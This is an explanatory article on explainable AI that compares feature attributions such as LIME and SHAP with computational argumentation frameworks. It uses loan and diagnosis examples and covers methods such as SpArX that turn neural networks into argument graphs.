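# Using computational argumentation to investigate an unsatisfactory AI explanation

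## Feature attributions and argumentation frameworks

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents the reasons for and against a claim as a graph. Each node is an argument, each edge shows that one argument counts for or against another, and a fixed rule computes from the graph how acceptable each argument is. The field grew out of logic and the study of reasoning with incomplete information. Many of its researchers now work on explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems. These explanations usually list the inputs that most influenced the output.

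*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor using a diagnostic model. The model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneeze and headache as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The doctor is the operator, who must decide whether to act on the output. The list gives "no fatigue" a negative weight, but doesn't show whether it is a reason against flu in its own right or only weakens headache as a sign of flu, since a headache without tiredness has many other causes. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of attributions for text classifiers, which can identify the words responsible for a classification but not how the model gets from those words to the class.

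### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, are both additive, which means that the numbers, added to a reference value, give the output or come close to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the common form as

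g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here m is the number of features, each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the reference. The reference is usually the model's average output, or its output on a neutral input such as an empty text (*The Explanation Game*, 2019).

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) finds the φ's by fitting a linear model. It first describes the case in terms a person can read, which may differ from the features used by the model being explained. For a text, these terms are the presence or absence of each word. LIME then removes words at random many times, runs the model being explained on each altered text, and gives more weight to texts closer to the original. Finally, it fits the linear model to these weighted results, with a cap on the number of words included. The coefficients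 of the linear model are the explanation, and each is a local slope that estimates how much the output changes near this case when the word is present.

Feature attributions can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Among the words with the most weight were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The researchers also acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear approximation that describes it faithfully.

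SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. One starts from the model's average output, with no feature known, reveals the features one at a time, and notes how much the expected output changes at each step. The change depends on what came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, the attribution of feature i is

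φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose there are two symptoms and the model's average output for flu is 0.10. The output rises to 0.30 given only the sneeze, 0.20 given only the headache, and 0.70 given both. The sneeze adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after the headache, so its attribution is the average of the two, 0.35. The headache adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after the sneeze, so its attribution is 0.25. The attributions sum to 0.60, the difference between the model's average output and its output given both symptoms.

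A different model could give this patient identical attributions by always adding 0.35 for the sneeze and 0.25 for the headache, whatever else is known. Each symptom would then contribute independently, whereas in the earlier model the symptoms count for little unless they occur together. Averaging removes this difference, which is the kind of thing the doctor was asking about.

The averaging still has a mathematical basis. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the output, they give zero to a missing feature, and they never fall when a model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. Because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, practical versions of SHAP approximate the exact calculation.

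The meaning of an attribution depends on choices that the operator rarely sees. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. For instance, someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be "absent". They can fill in values from a reference set or average over the cases that share the known features, but these procedures are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent. An attribution of 0.35 for the sneeze therefore compares this patient with some reference population, under some rule for absence. Without further assumptions about where the data came from, it is not a causal claim, so we cannot infer from it what would happen if the patient stopped sneezing.

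### Arguments that attack arguments

One can read an attribution as a primitive argument. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, point out that attribution methods already link inputs to outputs by weighted positive and negative relations. In a graph of these relations, though, every feature points at the output and none points at another feature, so if the missing fatigue bears on the headache, the graph cannot show it.

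The standard way to draw such things comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. His argumentation framework has two parts, a set of arguments and a relation that says which argument attacks which. What is inside an argument does not matter to the theory. Three arguments about the patient are enough to show how it works:

- A: The patient has the flu, because he sneezes and has a headache.
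- B: Sneezing and headache without fatigue do not point to flu.
- C: The entry "no fatigue" dates from last month, before he fell ill.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Dung uses sets of arguments to determine whether the doctor should accept A. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and, whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument.

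The set {A, C} is admissible because A and C do not attack each other, and C attacks B, the only argument that attacks either of them. {A} is not admissible because A does not counter B's attack, and {B} is not admissible because B does not counter C's. Any set that contains B together with A or C contains a conflict. {C} and the empty set are also admissible, but {A, C} is the largest admissible set, so on this evidence the doctor can keep the diagnosis. If someone then showed that the entry was from this morning, a new argument D would attack C, leaving A undefended again.

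Dung sums up the principle of argumentation with the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrates it with a quarrel between two people whose governments do not recognise each other. Each person blames the other's government for the lack of negotiations, so their arguments attack each other. Either argument is admissible by itself, but a cautious reasoner accepts neither. One speaker then breaks the tie by adding an argument that attacks only the other side's.

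### Supports, base scores and DF-QuAD

This is still too coarse for the doctor. An argument can only be in or out, and A combines the sneeze and the headache, so she cannot weigh them separately. A bipolar framework separates them by adding a second kind of edge, support, so that "he sneezes" and "he has a headache" can be separate arguments for the diagnosis. Support differs from defence in that C helps A only because B attacks A, while the sneeze helps the diagnosis even if nothing attacks it. User studies that Rago cites in *A Little of That Human Touch* suggest that people also distinguish the two.

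A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) is a bipolar framework in which every argument also has a base score, its weight apart from any attackers and supporters. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's strength, a matter of degree that takes its attackers and supporters into account.

When the graph is used to explain an output, one argument, the explanandum, represents that output. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, require that no edge leave the explanandum, that every other argument have a path to it, and that the graph have no cycles. One can then compute the strengths in a single pass from the outermost arguments inwards, in time proportional to the size of the graph. If the graph has cycles, the calculation must be repeated and may never converge, as Yin, Potyka and colleagues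 (2025) explain in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*.

The examples here use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD. In *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) designed it as a decision aid, to replace an earlier rule whose results could change abruptly. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and it computes them in two steps.

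The first step combines the attackers into one number and the supporters into another. Two attackers with strengths v₁ and v₂ combine as

v₁ + v₂ − v₁ × v₂

and a third attacker combines with the result in the same way, and so on. Supporters combine by the same formula. The order makes no difference, a single attacker or supporter keeps its own strength, and an empty group counts as 0. Call the combined attack v− and the combined support v+.

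The second step moves the base score up or down according to which side is ahead:

- if v− is at least v+, strength = base − base × (v− − v+)
- if v− is less than v+, strength = base + (1 − base) × (v+ − v−)

An argument's score moves from its base score towards 0 if the attack is stronger, or towards 1 if the support is stronger. The difference between attack and support determines what fraction of that distance it moves. If they are equal, the argument keeps its base score.

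In an example with invented numbers, the diagnosis "flu" has a base score of 0.5. It has one attacker, "no fatigue", at 0.4, and two supporters, the sneeze at 0.6 and the headache at 0.5. Nothing attacks or supports these three, so their strengths equal their base scores. The combined support is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the combined attack is 0.4. Support exceeds attack by 0.4, so the strength of "flu" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

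In the doctor's other reading, the arguments and base scores stay the same, but "no fatigue" attacks the headache instead of the diagnosis. The headache's strength drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and combined support becomes 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.72. The diagnosis now has no attackers, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86. Moving a single edge, which the doctor can inspect and dispute, has changed the result from 0.7 to 0.86.

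These strengths depend on assumptions, just as attributions do. Under DF-QuAD, a second supporter adds less than it would alone, and once one supporter has strength 1, the others add nothing. This will suit some subjects better than others. The quadratic energy semantics, another rule that Yin and colleagues describe, sums the supporters' strengths, subtracts the attackers' strengths and converts a positive total x into x² / (1 + x²) before adjusting the base score. On the doctor's first graph, it gives about 0.66, while DF-QuAD gives 0.7. The difference is harmless here, but an operator who plans to act only above a threshold should know which rule produced the number.

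### Faithfulness, and three uses of a graph

Both of the doctor's graphs make medical sense, but that doesn't show that either is true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

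They have a good thought experiment to show that better decisions by users don't prove an explanation is faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The dangerous case is a convincing but false explanation, such as one shown to a judge alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

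Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it leaves something out, and for almost any method a determined critic can find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

How worrying this is depends on where the graph came from. Čyras and colleagues sort argumentative explanations into three groups, but warn that the boundaries between them are not sharp.

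Sometimes the graph is derived from a model and corresponds to it exactly. For example, in PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them, pages and links become arguments, and the strength of a page's argument is its PageRank score. The survey's term for this is a complete post-hoc explanation. If the correspondence is exact, the graph can hardly be wrong about the model, though it may be far too large to read.

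In other cases the graph only approximates a model (an approximate post-hoc explanation). Researchers have drawn support graphs of this kind from Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models, to show how the variables depend on one another. Researchers then have to measure how faithful the graph is to the model. Methods that turn neural networks into graphs can belong to either group.

Some systems use the graph itself to make the decision, which makes the explanation intrinsic. One film recommender in the survey builds arguments for and against suggesting a film to a particular user. It doesn't recommend *Hulk* to a user named Ana because the argument against it defeats the argument for it. The explanation's faithfulness still needs testing, even though the graph produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other, and the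 graph's inputs are an obvious place to start. Another recommender in the survey extracts its graph from film reviews by automatic language processing. That graph may show the operator how the arguments combined but not why a review counted as praise.

The difference matters when the operator finds an edge she thinks is wrong. If the system uses the graph to make its decisions, or the graph corresponds exactly to the model, she has found a fault in the system itself. If the graph only approximates the model, the fault may be in the model or only in the approximation, and she can't tell which from the graph alone.

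## What the operator doubts, and what an attribution can answer

A surprising attribution raises the same uncertainty for the operator as an edge that looks wrong. Before she asks for a better explanation, she should work out what she doubts, because some doubts take much less work to settle than others. Leofante and colleagues distinguish three things a person can contest: the output for one case, the way the model reached that output, and the model as a whole. They set aside complaints about wrong input data because correcting an entry doesn't require changing the model, but an operator will often want to check the data first. She may also doubt the explanation rather than the model.

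### A loan refused over career breaks

Leofante and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a model that decides on loans by three rules:

- If an applicant is employed and has had no career breaks, the applicant has continuous employment.
- If an applicant has continuous employment, grant the loan.
- If an applicant does not have continuous employment, refuse the loan.

Someone may have written these rules by hand, or they may describe a trained classifier that computes "continuous employment" internally rather than receiving it as an input.

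Suppose an applicant with a job and past career breaks is refused a loan. She can contest the refusal without an explanation, but an explanation helps. If she learns that the breaks were the reason, she can bring evidence that her employer encouraged them for training. She can also contest the reasoning, by objecting to how the bank applied the definition of continuous employment to her and then refused her for lacking it. A bank manager or regulator can contest the model as a whole without an applicant's case, by reading the rules and objecting that the definition is too strict for anyone who has taken a break.

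Suppose the breaks were parental leave. If the explanation only lists "breaks" as a feature that counted against her, she can reply that she was on parental leave, but she can't say what the model did wrong with that information. If she sees the rule, she can object to the specific step that treats parental leave as an interruption of employment, because it puts everyone who takes leave at a disadvantage. This objection is stronger because it applies to other applicants too and suggests a remedy, which is to add an exception for parental leave to the bank's definition of an interruption.

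We can work out the SHAP values if we count a granted loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and assume that all four combinations of employment and breaks are equally common. The average output is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 once we know that the applicant is employed, and falls to 0 once we know about the breaks, whatever else we know. Averaged over both orders of learning these two facts, employment gets 0.125 and breaks get −0.375.

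These numbers are useful because they correctly direct attention to the breaks, and if that entry is a mistake, no further explanation is needed. But under the rules, a break overrides employment completely, while the numbers make it look as if her job partly made up for the breaks and another point in her favour might have changed the outcome.

SHAP values also leave out the intermediate step between an input and the decision. Imagine a second bank that refuses the unemployed, and refuses anyone with a career break because its model takes a break as a sign of low savings. Both banks make the same decision for every possible applicant, so SHAP, which uses only the outputs, gives the same attributions for both. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the axioms that researchers use to compare attribution methods. It is a sensible requirement if the question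 is which inputs mattered. But the applicant has a different complaint against each bank, and she can't learn which one to make from the SHAP values, however carefully they are computed.

### Many attributions as evidence about the whole model

One applicant's attribution reveals little about the bank's policy, but attributions for many applicants can reveal more. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) tests whether a model treats social groups equally by training a second classifier to guess each person's group from their attributions alone. If the second classifier does no better than chance, the test has found no difference in how the model treats the groups. If it does better, the attributions it relies on show where the treatment differs.

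If women at the bank had more career breaks than men, the attributions for "breaks" would differ by sex, and the test could detect this before anyone knew which borrowers would repay. Mougan Navarro uses a similar comparison to detect drift, by checking whether the attributions for a model's predictions differ between new data and the training data. The choice of attribution method also matters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares SHAP with LIME in the equal-treatment test on synthetic data and finds SHAP more stable.

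Attributions can give the bank manager a reason to suspect the model and an idea of where to look. She still needs an explanation of the model's general behaviour to find out that the problem is the definition of continuous employment.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

So far the attributions have been incomplete but not misleading. Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors make the more serious claim that even exact SHAP scores can point to the wrong feature.

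Their criticism depends on a logical notion of relevance. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines an abductive explanation as a set of features whose present values guarantee the output, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. For the refused applicant, the only abductive explanation is "breaks", so employment is irrelevant, yet SHAP gave it 0.125. That score is defensible because employed applicants do better than average, so learning that she was employed raised the expected output.

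An example by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, is harder to defend. Their classifier has two features and three possible outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the case being explained, both features are 1 and the output is 3. The output is 3 whenever feature 1 is 1, regardless of feature 2, and it always changes if feature 1 changes. Feature 1 is therefore the only relevant feature.

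To compute the SHAP scores, we again assume that all four rows are equally common. The average output is 2.5. It is 3 given only feature 1, 3.5 given only feature 2, and 3 given both.

- Feature 1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.
- Feature 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5.

The zero results from two effects that cancel, but an operator who sees only the final scores can't tell. If she rechecks the highest-scoring input first, she will recheck feature 2, which can't change the output unless feature 1 is wrong too.

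The problem comes from the rows where feature 1 is 0. These rows describe other cases, but the averages include them, so their outputs affect the scores for this case. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) points out that someone who can choose the outputs for such rows can change the scores more or less at will.

The critics have more general results to answer the objection that nobody would build a classifier like this one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, some yes/no classifier has a case where an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score and a relevant feature gets a score of zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that each of these faults also occurs with three features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds examples of misleading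 scores for models with continuous numerical outputs, including models whose output can't jump when an input changes slightly.

These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often a model trained on real data behaves this way. The mild fault, a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature, is probably common, since even a rule as simple as the bank's produces it. It is much less clear how often the only relevant feature scores zero.

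### Repairing the scores by changing the game

The critics propose keeping the Shapley value but changing how a set of features is valued. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that the fault lies in using the expected output as that value. It proposes giving a set the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the present output, and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, a sufficiently small change can count as no change.

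In the example above, the empty set then has value 0, feature 1 alone has 1, feature 2 alone has 0, and both together have 1. Feature 1 adds 1 and feature 2 adds 0 in either order, so their scores are 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that in this game a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

For some families of classifiers, fast algorithms exist for the ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the repaired scores is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst case. A better algorithm is unlikely to help much. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that deciding whether a feature is relevant is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers, so any score that respects relevance is also hard to compute. Marques-Silva replies to such worries that modern logic solvers often cope well with problems that are hard in the worst case.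 That may be right for moderately sized models, but an operator can't count on it.

A partial fix that takes less work is to replace the model with a yes/no test, "is the output the same as in this case?", and run the ordinary SHAP software on that. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on 112 cases from six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of the cases, and the modified version never did. Because the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, we can't infer from these results how common the problem is elsewhere. The fix also isn't guaranteed to work, since a model with only two outputs is already a yes/no test and the replacement changes nothing.

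### When attribution methods disagree

In practice, an operator is more likely to notice that two explanations of the same output don't match. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically.

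In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), for example, SHAP and LIME had eight of their ten most important features in common across the whole dataset, but ranked them in a different order. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A loan officer who wanted to know which feature most influences the model would get a different answer from each method.

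Even a single method can give different numbers after a change that seems unimportant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) sorted one continuous input, age, into bands without changing the classifier. The SHAP attribution for age changed by more than the method's run-to-run noise in all six conditions. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the condition, the SHAP attribution changed greatly although the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its noise in only two conditions, partly because LIME is noisier, with repeated runs 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's.

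The order of the features hardly changed in Patel's experiment, and the top three stayed the same. This suggests that an operator can trust which inputs a method ranks highest more than she can trust the exact numbers, at least while she stays with that method. For example, "age was among the top three" is a better basis for an objection than "age contributed 0.35".

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods measure different things. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. If that is right, a conflict between SHAP and LIME is a reason to find out what each method compared the case with, and to rerun LIME to see whether its answer was only noise, but it is not evidence of a fault in the model.

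### The case for staying with attribution

Operators still have reasons to use attributions. LIME and the general version of SHAP work on any model the operator can run on altered inputs, and nobody has to build or check a graph first. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes the specialised versions of SHAP for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, as needing less computation than LIME. If the operator only needs a list of inputs to check, an attribution will often be enough.

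She can also ask follow-up questions by changing an input and running the method again. If she removes the loan applicant's breaks, the SHAP score for employment rises from 0.125 to 0.375. So employment counts for more without breaks, which the original list didn't show.

TalkToModel lets users do this kind of rerunning through conversation. Slack, Krishna, Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Explaining machine learning models with interactive natural language conversations using TalkToModel*. The user types a question, and a language model translates it into a command in a small formal language, such as a request for an attribution or for a prediction on changed inputs. The system then runs the command and reports the result. In the user study, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel rather than a conventional dashboard to understand a disease-prediction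 model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure preference, and people can prefer a tool without making better decisions with it. Later in 2023, Feldhus and colleagues adapted the design for models that process text and called their system InterroLang.

With two yes/no inputs, four runs show the loan model's output for every combination, but with twenty inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the operator has to guess which ones are worth trying. Even the complete table of outputs would not contain "continuous employment", because the two imaginary banks have identical tables. Rerunning the model can show how inputs depend on each other, but to find the steps between input and output, the operator needs some access to the model's internals.

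### Arguing about which explanation to give

Sometimes an explanation is accurate but of the wrong kind. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) uses argumentation only for this problem. Its arguments are about which explanation method suits the person asking, and it treats the model being explained as a black box.

In the paper's example, an estate agency's model values a house below what the seller had hoped for, and the seller wants to know why. The agency can offer LIME or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different price. The system's rules favour methods that are trustworthy or give short explanations, and count against methods that are expensive to run. Trustworthiness takes priority over cost, and cost over brevity. A further argument is that LIME isn't trustworthy, because an attacker can manipulate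 its explanations to hide a model's biases. The paper reports that the system rejects LIME and uses the counterfactual, so the agency might tell the seller that one more balcony would have brought the price he wanted. This fits his question better than a list of influential features would.

The reported result doesn't seem to follow from the printed rules, though. The argument against expensive methods defeats LIME, but the facts list LIME as cheap and the counterfactual method as expensive. A method counts as trustworthy if it is stable, but the counterfactual method's stability is not among the listed facts. Read strictly, the rules appear to favour LIME. The slip does illustrate an advantage of the approach, since a reader can find the faulty step and object to it.

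Methnani and colleagues present the system as a proposal and name a user study as a next step. The system also assumes an accurate description of what the person asking knows and wants, which may be the hardest part to obtain. An operator with two methods to choose from can probably just try both.

The table gives the cheapest remedy that seems adequate for each kind of doubt.

| What the operator doubts | Cheapest adequate remedy |
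|---|---|
| The output for this case | Use an attribution to choose which inputs to check, then object with evidence about the case |
| Whether one input's effect depends on another | Change one of the inputs and rerun the attribution |
| The steps between the inputs and the output | Obtain a faithful account of those steps, as rules or as an argumentation framework |
| The model as a whole | Compare attributions across many cases to locate a problem, then get an explanation of the model's general behaviour |
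| The accuracy of the explanation | Rerun it and compare a second method; for a small model, compute which features are relevant |
| Whether this kind of explanation answers the question | Try another kind, such as a counterfactual |

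## Deriving an argumentation framework from a trained model

The applicant can object to a step in the bank's reasoning only if the explanation includes that step. Outputs alone don't reveal the steps, since two banks can make identical decisions for different reasons. Someone with access to the model's internals has to build the graph of arguments, usually the team that runs the model rather than the operator. This is easy in principle for one family of neural networks, because such a network is already a graph of arguments, though often an enormous one.

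### Reading a neural network as a QBAF

A feed-forward neural network, or multilayer perceptron, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The value that comes out is the neuron's activation. One common activation function is the logistic function

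s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights and the biases.

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that this calculation is itself a gradual semantics. His translation works as follows:

- Each neuron becomes an argument.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The edge keeps its weight.
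- The base score is s(bias), the activation the neuron would have if nothing attacked or supported it.
- The strength is the neuron's activation.

Computing the strengths from the inputs to the output repeats the network's calculation exactly, so this graph is a complete explanation, meaning it corresponds one to one with the model.

Suppose a small network scores loan applications. Input x1 is 1 if the applicant has a job, x2 is 1 if she has had a career break, and there are two hidden neurons between the inputs and the output:

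h1 = s(2x1 − x2)

h2 = s(−x1 + 2x2 − 2)

output = s(3h1 − 2h2 − 1)

For an applicant with a job and a break, x1 = x2 = 1, and the graph looks like this:

| Argument | Base score | Supporter (weight) | Attacker (weight) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | x1 (2) | x2 (1) | s(1) = 0.731 |
| h2 | 0.119 | x2 (2) | x1 (1) | s(−1) = 0.269 |
| output | 0.269 | h1 (3) | h2 (2) | s(0.655) = 0.658 |

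To compare this with SHAP, we take "absent" to mean 0. The output is then 0.565 with neither input, 0.825 with only the job, 0.233 with only the break, and 0.658 with both. SHAP attributes about 0.34 to the job and about −0.25 to the break, which correctly shows that the job helps and the break hurts.

The graph also shows that the job helps in two ways. It supports h1, which supports the output, and it attacks h2, which attacks the output. The first route matters more. Deleting the edge from the job to h1 lowers the output from 0.658 to 0.325, while deleting the edge from the job to h2 lowers it only to 0.548. An operator who thinks one of these edges is unjustified can use these numbers to judge whether it is worth disputing.

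The terms "attack" and "support" are apt here because Potyka proves that his semantics has nearly all the properties that researchers expect of a gradual semantics. For instance, strengthening an attacker can only weaken its target. His semantics also avoids a weakness of DF-QuAD, under which an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 leave the target at its base score, whatever else attacks or supports it. The term "base score" is less apt, because the 0.119 for h2 comes only from the bias that training produced, and nobody judged h2 to be implausible.

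Potyka doesn't present the translation as an explanation. He writes that networks remain hard to understand because of their size and density, and the translation changes neither. A modest network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 13,100 edges. The team can prove that the graph accurately represents the model and still have no explanation to give the operator.

### Merging neurons until the graph is readable

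Hamed Ayoobi, Nico Potyka and Francesca Toni proposed a way to shrink the graph in *SpArX* (2023), whose name is short for "sparse argumentative explanations". The method applies to multilayer perceptrons and has four steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record every hidden neuron's activation for every case.
2. Within each layer, sort neurons with similar activations into clusters. The team chooses how many clusters to keep.
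3. Replace each cluster with a single neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are averages over the cluster's members, and its outgoing weights are sums.
4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF in Potyka's way.

The last step is exact, so any error comes from the merging. In the loan network, the only neurons to merge are h1 and h2. Averaging their incoming weights gives 0.5 for the job and 0.5 for the break, their average bias is −1, and their outgoing weights sum to 3 − 2 = 1. For the same applicant, the merged neuron has strength 0.5, and the output is s(−0.5) = 0.378 instead of 0.658. If the bank grants loans above 0.5, the small graph explains a refusal, although the original network approves the loan.

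A second version of the merging rule produces local explanations, which only need to fit cases close to the one in question. It adjusts the outgoing weights so that the merged neuron passes on what its members passed on in those cases. When the outgoing weight is fitted to this applicant alone, it becomes 3.31 and the output is 0.658 again, exactly as in the original network. But the career break now supports the merged neuron, which supports the output, so the break appears to count in her favour, even though it lowered her score from 0.825 to 0.658 in the original network.

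SpArX would not merge these two neurons if others were available, because they behave so differently. But a team that keeps asking for a smaller graph will eventually force merges like this one, and comparing outputs won't reveal them.

For this reason, researchers measure two kinds of error. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original and the merged network. Structural unfaithfulness does the same for the hidden layers, comparing each original neuron's activation with that of its cluster. For this applicant, the local merge above has an input-output error of zero and a structural error of 0.107. In the SpArX paper's own experiments, the method gave more faithful explanations than existing methods, including LIME.

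In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues give the most detailed check of how merging affects the argument graph. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers on four datasets: iris flowers, diabetes, breast cancer, and COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal reoffending. They scored how much each argument and each edge contributed to an output, before and after merging. An argument's score was the sensitivity of the output to the argument's base score. An edge's score was its Shapley value, which is the edge's average effect on the output when it is added to different sets of the other edges.

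| | Scores of arguments | Scores of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons merged away | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Rank correlation with the original scores | 0.82 to 0.995 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| Share of the original top ten still in the top ten | 47% to 93% | 23% to 62% |

Merging preserves the arguments fairly well but not the edges. In 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and merging level, the most important edge of the original network remained among the top ten less than half the time. This is a problem for the loan applicant, because she wants to dispute the edge that lets parental leave count against continuous employment.

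I would not rely on the exact figures for edges. Computing Shapley values for edges is slow, so those networks had at most ten neurons per layer. The study also reports that edges moved by about 30% in the rankings at every level of merging. If that is a percentage of the ranking's length, it is close to the one third expected from two unrelated rankings, which is hard to reconcile with rank correlations of 0.7 and more. The top-ten figures, by contrast, may overstate the agreement, because a heavily merged graph may have little more than ten edges, and most of them would then be in the top ten however they were ranked. That probably explains why the edge results for COMPAS improve as merging increases.

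Even the illustration of SpArX shows the difficulty. In a small network for classifying irises, one neuron in the second hidden layer is fully on (activation 1.00). After merging, the outputs are practically unchanged, but the only argument left in that layer has a strength of 0.0001, and the only one in the layer before it has a strength of 0.0142. Because both strengths are close to zero, the output strengths must come almost entirely from the outputs' own base scores. An operator who asked why this flower counts as *Iris virginica* would find no reason in the merged graph.

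### How small a graph can get

SpArX clusters every layer by the activations of the original network. Kim and Lee (2025), in the preprint *ILLC*, tried to reduce the loss by compressing one layer at a time. Their method recomputes the activations with each compressed layer in place before clustering the next, so that each layer can correct for the error from the layers before it.

They tested this on one dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 numerical features. The networks had 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers with 100, 200 or 500 neurons per layer, and 80% of the neurons were removed. For the 10-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, input-output unfaithfulness over the whole dataset fell from 0.0337 to 0.0137. With 20 layers it fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104, and structural unfaithfulness fell from 0.434 to 0.408. The gains were much smaller in the widest networks, and some of those showed none.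 In two local tests, the new method did slightly worse than the old one on structure. The improvement looks real but modest, though there is only one dataset and no measure of how results vary between runs.

Kim and Lee's test also shows that even a compressed network can be far from readable. Removing 80% of the neurons from the 20-layer network with 100 neurons per layer leaves 20 arguments in each hidden layer, or 400 in total, and reduces the number of edges from about 193,000 to about 8,200. They measure what they call cognitive complexity by multiplying the numbers of clusters in all the hidden layers, which gives the number of possible paths through them. For this graph the product is 20 to the power of 20, or about 10²⁶. They don't show the resulting explanation because, they say, its form is the same as in SpArX.

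The trade-off is therefore severe for deep networks. A team would have to merge far beyond 80% to get a graph of perhaps twenty arguments, and these results offer no evidence that the structure would survive. The prospects are better for a network with one or two small hidden layers. Many models for tabular data could be this small, and a team that expects its decisions to be contested has a reason to keep them small.

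### Selecting neurons instead of merging them

A team can also leave most of the network out of the framework, as *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, or DAX, does (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020). DAX works beyond multilayer perceptrons, and the paper applies it to several kinds of network, including convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

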